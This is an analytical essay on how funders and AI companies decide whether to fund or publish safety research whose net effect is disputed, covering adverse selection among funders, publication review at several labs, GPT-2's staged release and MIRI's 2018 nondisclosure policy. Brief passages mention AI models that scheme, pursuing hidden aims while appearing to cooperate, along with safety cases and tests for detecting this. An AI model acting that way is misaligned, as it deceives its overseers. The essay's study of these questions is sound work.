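SFF only requires Recommenders to skim each application that has a Speculation Grant, and a skim could easily miss a capability externality. The Recommender from the earlier round recalled that usually one person investigated an organisation, and not for very many hours, and that some applicants received six- or seven-figure sums based on remarkably little.

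By default, SFF's 2026 grants require recipients to release all their intellectual property openly, which creates a further difficulty for research like this. Releasing most research openly benefits everyone, but funding the reading method on these terms would commit the team to publishing it, and would rule out giving it only to auditors. SFF allows exceptions, such as for hardware that reveals tampering, which might work less well if its design were public. The team could ask for a similar exception, but would have little reason to if it already planned to post its results. A Recommender who shared Tom's fears would then have to think of the exception instead.

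### What a refusal tells the next funder

Manifund gives individuals, called regrantors, a budget to spend on projects they choose without a panel's approval. A regrantor who thinks like Ruth can therefore fund the reading method without consulting anyone who thinks like Tom. Other funders may have already reviewed and rejected the project by the time this regrantor hears of it.

For example, suppose 100 good projects and 100 harmful ones seek funding, with the same values and errors as in the previous section. A first funder, as accurate as the single reviewer in that section, funds 84 of the good projects and 16 of the harmful ones. That leaves 16 good projects and 84 harmful ones unfunded. A second funder of equal skill, who judges independently and doesn't know about the refusals, approves about 13 of each. Although the two funders are equally good judges, 84 percent of the projects the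 first one approves are good, compared with only half of those the second approves.

Separate funders face this adverse selection, but a funder who knows about the refusals can correct for it. If funding a harmful project is as bad as rejecting a good one, the second funder should approve only projects rated above 0.83, rather than above zero. It would then fund about nine good projects and three harmful ones.

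In 2023 an LTFF grantmaker warned new donors about this problem and gave anonymised examples of refused applications. The one closest to research whose net effect is disputed was full of buzzwords and had a few endorsements from people in the community. The managers read it carefully and discussed it, but still couldn't tell how the work differed meaningfully from other AI capabilities research. A donor who relied on the endorsements would have got a very different impression.

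Most of the other examples concern competence or honesty. One academic described a line of research as new, but a scientist in a neighbouring field told the grantmaker that it was common there. Some applicants had produced little or nothing with earlier grants. Another funder had already refused one applicant and, when the grantmaker asked why, reported serious doubts about the project leader's competence in a sensitive field.

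Many of these projects later got money from other grantmakers or private donors, and some donors didn't know about the earlier refusal. Several donors told an LTFF manager that they had funded a project because they were confident the LTFF would fund it and they could act faster. When the manager checked, the LTFF had already refused some of those projects, and the manager doubted that some of the others would have passed.

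In the cases this grantmaker remembered, other donors often funded projects that one funder had refused. The examples can't be used to estimate how often this happens in general, because the grantmaker chose them partly for their relevance to downside risk, changed details and merged some cases. The grantmaker also didn't report what the projects went on to do, so it's unclear whether the later donors made mistakes or corrected the LTFF's.

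In one example with a known outcome, the grantmaker had minor concerns about an applicant's history and began to investigate, then learned that another funder had already made the grant, apparently without the same checks. None of the concerns came true. The grantmaker saw this as an example of how too much caution can do more harm than good. If the LTFF had been the only possible funder, the applicant would have had to wait for the investigation to finish.

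The grantmaker thinks publishing its refusals would often be unwise, impractical or plainly unethical. An assessment may rest on private information. Writing up the reasons takes time, and publishing them can look like a powerful funder attacking a weaker applicant. Fear of public criticism could also discourage promising people from applying. Other funders might give a subjective judgement more weight than it deserves, so one mistaken refusal could lead them to refuse the applicant too.

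That last risk is a form of correlated error, and it limits how far funders should share verdicts. If every funder treats the LTFF's refusal as final, the second funder in the calculation above adds nothing, and the 16 good projects that the first one missed get no money. The grantmaker accepts that independent funders are more likely to pick up unusual but excellent projects. But a new funder usually can't tell whether others never saw an application or refused it for reasons that were good, bad or irrelevant to the new funder.

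A refused application may also be useless rather than harmful. In an earlier online discussion, an organiser of a group of individual donors responded to a similar warning by saying that most weak proposals would have roughly no impact and weren't especially risky. If that is right, funding projects that others have refused usually wastes money and only sometimes causes harm. This is less reassuring when people disagree about whether the research helps or harms, since the first funder may have refused it because it expected harm.

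The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) shares some information with other funders, but rarely its reasons for saying no. It may pass an application to a funder who could be interested, but it doesn't share its evaluations more widely unless the applicant agrees. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) recommends further funding to other donors, beyond the amount Tallinn provided. This helps donors find projects that somebody likes, but not learn that somebody thinks a project is dangerous.

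The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also doesn't expect its refusals to last. It gives no feedback to applicants it doesn't recommend, but it encourages them to apply again because each annual round includes new Recommenders with different views (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026). This is a sensible way to correct mistaken refusals, but it also means that a new set of people might overestimate a harmful project's value each year. SFF doesn't generally track what grantees do after a grant, so no one can tell from its record which effect is larger.

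The number of independent donors may soon grow sharply. Chen and Habryka expect staff at AI companies, particularly Anthropic, to give away large sums. Habryka finds it plausible that this money could rise from about $100 million in 2026 to $10 billion in 2027, though this is a guess made in conversation. Even a much smaller increase would bring in donors who don't know which projects others have refused, or whom to ask.

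### When a filter is worth having

Someone from Manifund's side, replying to the LTFF grantmaker, questioned whether adverse selection deserved much effort. They compared funding projects to improve the long-term future to investing in very young companies, where one enormous success can make up for 99 failures and the worst mistake is to miss it. Another commenter objected that an investor can lose only the money invested, whereas a bad grant can do further damage, for example by supporting someone who shows poor judgement about infohazards and acts alone.

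The Manifund reply accepted that this was a real concern but argued that its weight depends on how large and how common the harms are. It gave two invented portfolios of 100 projects. In the first, called the *mild portfolio* here, one project is worth +1000, four are worth −100 each, and 95 are worth about zero. In the second, the *severe portfolio*, two are worth +1000 each, three are worth −1000 each, and 95 are worth about zero. Funding everything yields +600 in the mild portfolio and −1000 in the severe one.

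We now add a filter, meaning any screening step that refuses some projects. It removes a share h of the harmful projects and a share g of the good ones.

- In the mild portfolio, the filter prevents 400h of harm and gives up 1000g of benefit. It pays only if h is more than 2.5 times g.
- In the severe portfolio, it prevents 3000h of harm and gives up 2000g of benefit. It pays whenever h is more than two-thirds of g.

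The table shows the expected total value under four policies. The last row uses the error rates of the single reviewer from the previous section.

| Policy | Harmful projects removed | Good projects lost | Mild portfolio | Severe portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund everything | 0% | 0% | +600 | −1000 |
| Refuse half at random | 50% | 50% | +300 | −500 |
| Weak filter | 30% | 15% | +570 | −400 |
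| Single reviewer | 84% | 16% | +776 | +1200 |

The weak filter is twice as likely to stop a harmful project as a good one, but it still makes the mild portfolio worse. Refusing projects at random improves the severe portfolio, because that portfolio does harm overall and funding less of it reduces the harm. Even a filter somewhat more likely to stop good projects than harmful ones would improve it.

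A reviewer as accurate as the one in the model is worth having in both cases, so the Manifund argument holds only if real reviewers are much worse at recognising the best projects. The reply makes this claim, citing Manifold, a prediction-market company that two other funders turned down before a grant programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander backed it. One case, told by someone who shared in the success, can't establish how often screening rejects the best projects, but it fits the idea that the most valuable proposals often look odd at first.

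The reply was also aimed at a stricter policy, in which a funder picks the ten best-looking projects out of 100 and refuses the rest. Even if the funder keeps every harmful project out of its ten, in the mild portfolio this policy beats funding everything only if the one great project has more than a 60 percent chance of being picked. Screening out projects that look dangerous is therefore easier to defend than admitting only those that look excellent, and it is closer to what the AI Risk Mitigation Fund describes.

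The calculation leaves out reviewers' time and the money spent on the 95 projects that achieve nothing, both of which matter to a funder with a limited budget. It also depends on someone knowing which projects are good, which is a larger problem for contested-sign research. Ruth would list the reading method among the great successes, while Tom would list it among the disasters. If they disagree in the same way about interpretability work in general, Ruth will think that funders hold something like the mild portfolio and should refuse very little, while Tom will think that they hold the severe one. They would then favor opposite policies even if both accepted the arithmetic.

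A grant's size doesn't show which portfolio it belongs in. One grantmaker who funds AI projects privately warns against confusing small grants with low stakes, since a few thousand dollars can pay for work whose harms far exceed its cost. The grantmaker suggests approving a small project quickly if it seems great and the funder can hardly imagine regretting the grant much more than burning the money. That rule would cover most stipends and workshops, but not the reading method, even if the team asked for only $5,000.

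## How do AI companies decide which safety research to publish?

If the team with the reading method worked at an AI company, it would need the company's permission to publish, though not a grant. The company would decide through an internal *publication review* whether, when and in what detail to make the result public. Anthropic has explained what it withholds and why, and Google DeepMind has named its review bodies. Most of what is publicly known about review at OpenAI and Meta comes from former employees and from unnamed people who spoke to journalists.

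### What the companies say about their own rules

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's research into three areas. Capabilities research makes AI systems generally better at tasks, and Anthropic says it generally doesn't publish this work, to avoid speeding up progress. Research on "alignment capabilities" develops ways of training models to be more helpful, honest and harmless. "Alignment science" tests whether those methods work, and includes mechanistic interpretability. Anthropic sets no such limit on publishing research in the two safety areas, and says it has focused on releasing a steady stream of safety research for the whole field.

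The reading method would fit both categories. It is interpretability research, but Anthropic also counts anything that makes language models more efficient as capabilities research. Someone would have to decide which description matters more, and Ruth and Tom disagree about that. The categories are clear enough for a faster training algorithm or a new test for deception, but they are little help with research whose value is disputed.

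The statement was still on Anthropic's website in July 2026. This doesn't show how strictly the company follows it, and the word "generally" allows exceptions. Another restraint in the same document has weakened. Anthropic wrote that it trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and at first put safety research ahead of public release, to avoid showing off new capabilities. It has since released models that it described as advancing the frontier.

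Rohin Shah, who heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, gave a general reason not to rely too heavily on such statements. Speaking for himself in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice non-profit, he said that a company that wants to escape a commitment made in a blog post will be able to. His example was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for developing more powerful models, which made strong commitments in its first version and softened many of them later.

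In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says it will examine Claude's behaviour in "alignment assessments" and publish the findings in the reports it issues about its models. This promise is easier to check than a general promise to publish research, because outsiders can see whether a report is missing but usually can't see that a company has decided not to publish a paper.

Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes a Responsibility and Safety Council, chaired by Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a vice president. The council evaluates research, projects and collaborations against the company's AI Principles. A separate AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, considers extreme risks from future systems and, according to Google DeepMind (2025), makes recommendations on safety measures. Both councils advise, but neither description establishes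 who approves a paper or whether a council can block its publication.

### What researchers and reporters describe

DeepMind seems to have tightened its review considerably by early 2025. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the company had introduced a tougher review process and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (recounted in Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). Researchers also needed multiple approvals, according to a news item on the same report, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

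The *Financial Times* based its report on seven unnamed current and former DeepMind scientists, who said the changes aimed to protect the company's competitive edge, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to wider research, which is compatible with an embargo. Nolan's August 2026 article mentions no later relaxation of the restrictions.

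Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on AI systems and left DeepMind a month before the report appeared, supports part of this account. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years, and that he had managed to publish only by forcing papers through regardless of the rules. He believes that research on security flaws should be open by default and that papers shouldn't be hedged like legal briefs, which suggests that reviewers objected to wording as well as to subjects. He kept the details of his complaints private, so DeepMind's side of the dispute is missing.

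Carlini's experience suggests that security research did not pass review easily at DeepMind, even though its purpose is to make AI systems safer. If a determined researcher can push a paper through, the published papers may be the ones with the most stubborn or senior authors rather than the least harmful ones.

Carlini expected Anthropic to be different. After more than twenty hours of conversations there, he concluded that the company considers safety work research and publishes it, but doesn't consider training the best models or designing products research and keeps that work private. This matches the policy Anthropic stated in 2023, although the reason Anthropic gave then was that it was trying not to hasten AI progress. Carlini hadn't yet started his job there, and he admits that he received assurances other people might not get.

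Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, helped write several versions of the company's publication rules. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (October 2024), he wrote that the company was now so prominent, and reviewed its outputs from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on every topic he thought important. He considered some limits reasonable but said that for him they had "become too much". The limits were only part of his reason for leaving, as he also wanted independence and time for other work.

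Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence, and that the communications side of the company had growing influence. According to a later Fortune article (2024), chief executive Sam Altman had earlier rebuked Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI.

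In late 2025 a similar dispute arose over OpenAI's economic research. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* summarises a *Wired* report that the company had become more guarded about negative findings, such as data on the jobs AI might replace, and that at least two employees had left as a result. One was the data scientist Tom Cunningham, who reportedly wrote in an internal message that the team was in effect working as OpenAI's advocacy arm. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* notes that some of the other people making the claim spoke anonymously.

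The evidence about Meta is weaker. In October 2025 *The Information* reported that research from FAIR, Meta's long-established lab, had to pass stricter internal review before release. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*, the report relied on six people familiar with the matter, and chief AI scientist Yann LeCun had considered stepping down, partly over an appointment elsewhere in the company. heise online's *FAIR* adds that Meta wanted researchers to work more on products and publish less, because other companies could benefit from the papers.

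A Meta spokesperson answered that the company had "not prevented researchers from publishing". That can be true even if the review became slower and stricter. The accounts are about FAIR's work in general and don't mention a separate rule for safety papers. They may also be out of date. PYMNTS's *LeCun’s Exit Deals a Blow to Meta’s AI Ambitions Amid Cost Pressures* reports that Meta later cut about 600 AI jobs, including some at FAIR, and that LeCun left.

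Together, these accounts make it likely that review became stricter at DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta between about 2023 and 2025. They can't show how often any company refuses a safety paper. Researchers whose papers pass easily have no reason to tell a journalist, and none of the four companies appears to publish how many papers it receives, delays and refuses.

Strict review may also drive researchers away. According to figures Nolan reports from Zeki Data, a firm that tracks AI staff, DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left in mid-2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's analysts think the publication rules may have contributed, while current and former staff mentioned rivals' pay, low morale and shares in companies about to go public. A quarter of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic, which also withholds capabilities research,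 so a general wish to publish more can't explain all the departures. Those who leave also know what is in the papers DeepMind is withholding.

### GPT-2, the model released in stages

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is much better documented, although GPT-2 was a language model rather than a safety paper. OpenAI announced the model in February but released only a small version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, then the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November.

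OpenAI said it released the models in stages because its researchers worried about what malicious people might do with the largest, since larger models tend to write more coherent text. In a report that VentureBeat quoted, the researchers said this gave them time to analyse the risks and to use what they learned from smaller models when deciding about larger ones.

OpenAI also let four research organisations examine the full model before the public could. OpenAI reported in August 2019 that researchers at Cornell University studied how readily people believe generated disinformation, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. Teams at the universities of Oregon and Texas worked on bias and on detecting machine-written text.

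OpenAI published its conclusions when it released the full version of GPT-2 in November. People gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version. The small increase over the 774-million-parameter version made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. The Middlebury researchers had shown that someone could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, but the company thought this rate was too low to rely on the detector alone.

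OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat. GPT-2 may have been too weak to do much damage, the delay in releasing the full model may have given people time to prepare, or misuse may have gone unnoticed. There is no comparable case in which the full model was released at once, so the record can't show which explanation is right.

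Other developers also held back at first. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had publicly released a full-size model. Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI had adopted their own staged releases. By November, however, other developers had released larger models. If those releases were harmful, they were an example of the unilateralist's curse, but the developers may have been right that the danger was small.

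Many academics doubted at the time that GPT-2 was dangerous enough to justify delaying its release. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) recalls that critics called the claimed dangers overblown or disingenuous, and that some suspected a publicity stunt. One AI publication wrote an open letter urging OpenAI to release the model. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted." Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said the field would need many precedents for handling high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was setting one. If he was right, the delay had some value as practice even if GPT-2 was harmless.

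The argument resumed in 2025, when OpenAI wrote that it had treated GPT-2 with outsized caution because it then expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden leap. Brundage, who had been closely involved in the decision to stage the release, replied that nobody had based it on that assumption and that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its caution. He also worried that, under the new account, people who want a delay would have to prove that danger is imminent. His worry is reasonable, because an uneventful release is weak evidence that caution was unnecessary, and reviewers who relax after each one will keep relaxing until a release does harm.

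### Withholding a result while using it

Publication review limits who else learns of a result, but the company can still use it. OpenAI's own researchers had the full GPT-2 during the nine months when the company withheld it from the public. Anthropic says it uses its capabilities research, most of which it doesn't publish, to build and improve the models its safety researchers study.

An invented example shows how much this matters for the reading method. Company A is on course to build a dangerous system in 36 months, and its rival B in 42. Any company that uses the cheaper training will build its system six months sooner.

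| What happens to the method | A's date | B's date | First dangerous system | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses it | Month 36 | Month 42 | Month 36 | 6 months |
| A publishes it | Month 30 | Month 36 | Month 30 | 6 months |
| A keeps it secret and uses it | Month 30 | Month 42 | Month 30 | 12 months |
| B keeps it secret and uses it | Month 36 | Month 36 | Month 36 | None |

If company A discovers the method, keeping it secret does not delay the first dangerous system and only doubles A's lead. If company B discovers it, secrecy does keep the first dangerous system from arriving sooner, but the two companies then finish at the same time, which might tempt both to cut corners.

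Whether A's longer lead is good depends on how much one trusts A. Someone who trusts the company might hope it will spend the extra months on safety before B catches up. Someone who thinks A is the most likely source of a catastrophe would prefer publication to secrecy, because the first system arrives in month 30 either way, but publication gives B, academics and regulators a way to look for deceptive models. Ruth would also regret that B has to build its systems without the readings. Tom, who fears lost time, would want A to stop using the method, which can't be achieved through publication review.

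A company might also review how it uses results internally. DeepMind's council evaluates projects as well as research, so it could in principle advise a team not to put a method into practice. But the public accounts of review at the four companies concern what they release, and none describes a rule against using a result that is too risky to publish. The problem is smaller for an organisation that trains no frontier models, such as MIRI, because it has less to gain from using the results it keeps secret.

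Secrecy makes most sense when the danger comes from outsiders. In his interview, Shah gave the example of tests that measure whether a model could help someone build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Details of these tests could help someone build such a weapon, and he thinks many external evaluators protect information less well than Google does. Google presumably doesn't want to build one, so keeping the results inside the company adds little risk. Shah also mentioned keeping algorithmic progress from spreading as a possible priority, though he is fairly uncertain about it. The company would use those advances itself, so its trustworthiness matters much more in that case.

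Publishing safety research helps protect people who distrust an AI company, because outsiders can check the company's claims. DeepMind published a *safety case*, a structured argument that its models could not scheme, meaning pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) reviewed that argument from outside the company and found substantive new concerns that affected how far it applied. They warn that developers who write their own safety cases face confirmation bias and conflicting incentives. A single review can't show how often outsiders would find such problems, but this one was possible only because DeepMind had made the document public.

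Shah suggests a compromise for people who don't trust a company to judge itself. Outside auditors would get substantial access, spend a long time learning the details, and publish a redacted report. An auditor could learn the reading method in confidence, apply it to company A's models, and announce only whether they seemed deceptive. This would give Ruth much of the protection she wants. It wouldn't help Tom, because A would still be training its models for a fifth less money.

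### Telling safety motives from commercial ones

Outsiders learn almost nothing about a company's motives when it withholds capabilities research, because even a company that cared only about profit would keep a cheaper training method from its rivals. A reviewer who worries about both rivals and catastrophe will naturally mention catastrophe, the more respectable worry, so a commercial motive can pass as a safety motive without anyone lying. The claim that a paper contains an infohazard is also hard to challenge, since a full explanation might spread the information the company wants to contain.

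A company's decision about whether to publish is more revealing when the results would embarrass it but be useless to a rival developer. A study of job losses caused by AI, or a paper showing that a company's model performs worse than its competitors' models, doesn't help anyone train a stronger model, so fear of speeding up capabilities can't justify suppressing it. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* recounts researchers' claims in the *Financial Times* that DeepMind had held back work of this kind.

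The researchers said DeepMind had also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Its reason is harder to judge in this case, because publishing could help attackers exploit a flaw that OpenAI hadn't fixed. A company worried about that would tell OpenAI privately and publish after the flaw was fixed. If DeepMind still didn't publish then, it probably had another reason.

How much outsiders can learn about a company's motives from a withheld paper depends on the type of paper, as some invented figures show. Suppose an outsider initially thinks a company is equally likely to be motivated by safety or by reputation. If either kind of company would withhold a new training method 90 percent of the time, seeing it do so leaves the odds even. But suppose a company motivated by safety would suppress an unflattering study of jobs 10 percent of the time, and one motivated by reputation 60 percent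 of the time. A single confirmed suppression then raises the probability that the company is motivated by reputation to 86 percent. In practice, outsiders rarely get confirmation, and one company can have different motives for different papers.

Who has the final say also matters. The head of OpenAI's economic research, Aaron Chatterji, reports to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, who is known for damage control, according to Gizmodo. The team's findings can therefore pass through someone whose job is to protect the company's public standing, though this doesn't prove that Lehane interfered with any study. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a set of recommendations to AI labs, proposes review boards of safety and security staff, who would apply a questionnaire about catastrophic risk before each release. Such a board would at least ask the right questions, but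 its members would still be employees, and their shared interest in the company's success would tend to bias their judgments in the same direction.

The form of a delay is another clue to the company's motive. OpenAI linked each stage of GPT-2's release to research on misuse, and said in August 2019 that a worrying finding could change its plan for the full model. A fixed six-month embargo on "strategic" papers looks more like a way to protect a product, because it ends whether or not the risk has changed. Someone who wants to slow AI progress might still welcome the delay, whatever the company's reason for it.

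A company's conduct should fit its stated reason for withholding a method. If the company fears that outsiders might misuse the method, it can consistently use it internally, but if it says that faster AI progress is dangerous, using the method to train a stronger model undermines that explanation. Anthropic answers that safety research requires work on models near the frontier. This is a serious argument, but it could also justify everything a commercial rival would do, so outsiders should give more weight to what the company gives away. By publishing safety methods that competitors can copy, it gives up a possible advantage, though it also attracts researchers like Carlini.

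*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* also recommends that labs store unpublished findings in private repositories with time stamps. A trusted auditor could later read the rejected papers and the reasons reviewers recorded, then count how many papers would have helped a rival, how many would have helped an attacker, and how many would only have embarrassed the company.

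## What did MIRI's 2018 nondisclosure policy do, and what came of it?

In 2018 MIRI began keeping its research results internal by default. This was stricter than publication review at a company, which usually begins when researchers have a result they want to release. Two years later MIRI's leaders gave up on the main project they had kept secret, and it is hard to tell from outside whether the secrecy contributed.

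### The research and the rule

MIRI explained the policy in a long November 2018 post signed Nate (2018). Nate Soares, who then led the institute, wrote it with other staff. He called the aim of MIRI's research *deconfusion*, meaning becoming able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". For example, at ten he couldn't make sense of the idea that infinity plus eight is still infinity, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty he understood it because he had learned better concepts that later mathematicians had worked out.

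MIRI wanted to do the same for ideas such as "optimisation", so that developers of very powerful AI could aim it precisely at a task. Logical induction, one of its earlier results, assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Soares cared less about the algorithm than about the fact that, a few years before, nobody could have written down any theory of how to do this.

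The most ambitious work the policy covered began in 2017. Developers train today's neural networks by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts a model's numbers to reduce its errors and produces models that are hard to understand. Soares, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein hoped to find an equally general way to build systems that people could understand and direct from the start. MIRI's staff wrote software to test their ideas, much of it in the programming language Haskell. Soares didn't expect to match machine learning on speed or cost, and he guessed that most outsiders would see no practical use in the work.

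Under the policy, MIRI would keep most results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. Soares didn't say who would make that decision or how, whereas Conjecture, an AI company, later published a procedure for handling its own secrets.

A default matters most for results that nobody examines. Suppose an institute produces 100 results in a year and has time to assess 20. Publishing by default would release the other 80, including any harmful ones, while withholding by default would keep back all 80, including any that would have helped. MIRI's rule would have required Ruth to name a specific benefit of releasing the reading method, but it wouldn't have settled her disagreement with Tom.

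### Why Soares preferred secrecy

Soares thought nobody could tell in advance whether successful deconfusion would also speed up AI capabilities, and he gave two mathematical examples to show why. The first is interval arithmetic. A computer normally stores the square root of 2 as one rounded number, but in interval arithmetic it stores a lower and an upper bound, say 1.41 and 1.42, and carries both through every later step. Squaring them gives a range from 1.9881 to 2.0164, so the user knows how far off the answer could be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. If MIRI's insights were like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible.

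The other is probability theory, which was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. It can't sort pictures of cats on its own, though, and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking about it much. If MIRI's insights were like probability theory, publishing them might hasten dangerous AI years later, by a route nobody had foreseen. Soares couldn't tell which kind MIRI would find, so he favoured delaying releases, possibly for a very long time.

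Soares thought that if deep learning was already close to producing artificial general intelligence, new foundations would have little time to influence capabilities research, so publishing them would matter less. But MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, and he didn't want a plan that was safe only if they were short. Urgency gave him a separate reason for the policy, because it made him reluctant to spend researchers' time explaining unfinished work.

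He also believed that secrecy helped people think. Many MIRI researchers knew that an alignment idea might turn out to help capabilities, so they avoided ideas whose consequences they hadn't worked through. Because they rarely had time to do that, they were avoiding a wide range of ideas that might include the best ones. MIRI tried closed retreats and closed rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside without a long and irritating process. Researchers reported that they thought more freely there.

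The policy therefore let researchers pursue an idea and mention it to colleagues without first judging its safety, which they now had to do only before sharing it outside the institute. Soares found this useful even when the fears turned out to be silly.

With the later review, researchers may pursue ideas they would otherwise have dropped as too dangerous, and those ideas can then leak. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician whose research MIRI funded, instead abandoned any line of research she thought would increase risk and published most of the rest. Her approach leaves no dangerous results to keep secret, but it works only if she can see the danger at the start, which Soares thought was often impossible.

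The evidence that secrecy freed people's thinking is weak. It consists of researchers' own reports, with no comparison group, and a retreat differs from an ordinary week in many ways besides secrecy. MIRI (2020) later observed that small research retreats seemed to produce unusually productive conversations, presumably in part because they were novel and short. Many of its researchers also found that they benefited greatly from living and working together in the countryside during the pandemic. The closed retreats might have gone just as well if everyone had been free to talk about them afterwards.

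The problem Soares described also arises in biosecurity, according to one reader who responded when Bensinger (2018) shared the announcement on LessWrong in *On MIRI's new research directions*. People in that field avoid talking publicly about how to prevent certain attacks, in case they give someone the idea. The reader agreed that separating what one thinks about from what one discusses has a real downside.

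Soares also argued that, danger aside, other scientists could wait for a more refined version of MIRI's work. He compared the current work, at best, to the hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams in which the physicist Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electricity and magnetism. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed those discoveries in three lines of equations. Soares often met people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood their purpose, so he doubted that other scientists were losing much.

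The comparison also supports publishing. As Soares himself recounts, Maxwell found his equations by reading Faraday's work, which he couldn't have done if Faraday had kept it secret. The argument also makes MIRI's silence harder to interpret, because outsiders couldn't tell whether a withheld result was dangerous or whether nobody had wanted to spend a month writing it up.

### Staff and money

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, raise money and get useful criticism. It would also do less to help researchers elsewhere, and keeping secrets would be a burden. He thought MIRI could now accept these drawbacks because money was less scarce than it had been.

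Hiring held up well. At the end of 2017, MIRI aimed to add about ten researchers in two years. It added three in 2018, and in its review of that year it predicted that the two-year total would most likely be six to eight. In December 2019, MIRI (2019) reported that it had added eight, the top of that forecast, with a ninth due in February. Five of the eight therefore joined after the policy became public.

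In 2018 MIRI ran eight workshops to introduce computer scientists to AI risk and look for recruits. One participant joined full-time that year, four became interns, and about ten more had good prospects of joining. MIRI also paid interns more, to attract engineers with other offers. The nondisclosure policy may have made each hire more expensive without reducing the number of hires.

We also can't count the people who never applied. One reader on LessWrong pointed out that someone who might join MIRI in five years prepares by reading what it publishes now. He suggested that MIRI post even rough notes once it understood a subject well enough to be confident that the notes were safe to share, since dedicated students would read them.

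MIRI's income didn't collapse either, but it came to depend much more on one funder. The table compares MIRI's own figures for 2018, when the policy was public for only the last few weeks, with those for 2020.

| | 2018 | 2020, up to December |
|---|---|---|
| From Open Philanthropy | $1.4 million | $4.38 million |
| From everyone else | about $3.7 million | about $2.0 million |
| Total received | about $5.1 million | about $6.4 million |
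| Spending for the year | about $3.75 million | just over $7.4 million (expected) |

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, supplied 27 percent of MIRI's funding in 2018 and 69 percent in 2020. Other donors gave a little over half as much in 2020 as in 2018, but the nondisclosure policy may not be the reason. In 2018, one cryptocurrency investor gave $1.02 million, and that year's fundraiser brought in $951,000. MIRI held no formal fundraiser at the end of 2020.

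Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records a two-year grant of $2,652,500, awarded in February 2019. That figure includes money added in November. In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended another $7,703,750, nearly three times as much. MIRI counted only part of this as 2020 income, so the rest was presumably for later years.

A committee set the size of both grants by aggregating its members' judgements. Open Philanthropy said its view of the basic pros and cons of supporting MIRI was much the same as in earlier write-ups, but it didn't say whether any committee member had seen the secret research. Before its 2017 grant, an anonymous expert had at least been able to read and praise a published result. The 2019 and 2020 grants show that MIRI could still raise large sums, but they aren't evidence that the secret work was good, because the committee may have been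 relying on MIRI's earlier record and on what its members knew of the people involved.

At least one regular donor stopped giving because of the policy. This donor reviewed AI safety organisations every year, had supported MIRI for many years and considered its work groundbreaking. In 2018 the donor decided they could not give in good faith without knowing what MIRI was doing, and also noted that MIRI already had a large budget and reserves.

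### Help from outside

A doctoral student working on related problems wrote on LessWrong that it would be frustrating to write a dissertation that merely duplicated MIRI's hidden insights, though he still thought the policy might be worthwhile. Soares had acknowledged the risk of duplicated work, and that releasing results later leaves other people less time to build on them.

Another reader compared AI safety to spacecraft software. NASA sometimes has three teams write the same program separately and uses the majority result, because separate teams are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same place. The reader wanted several independent safety teams for the same reason. Secrecy can reduce shared errors by keeping MIRI's mistakes from spreading, but it also prevents anyone from comparing MIRI's answer with other groups' answers.

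*Risks from Learned Optimization*, which several MIRI researchers and outside collaborators published in 2019, shows what MIRI could gain from openness. It considers how a trained system might develop aims different from those its developers trained it for. MIRI was extremely happy with the new research and discussion that followed across the field. The secret work might not have had the same reception, since Soares had found that few people understood why logical induction mattered. A reader who defended the policy also pointed out that hardly anyone outside MIRI had checked its research when it was open, so MIRI couldn't lose much criticism by keeping its work secret.

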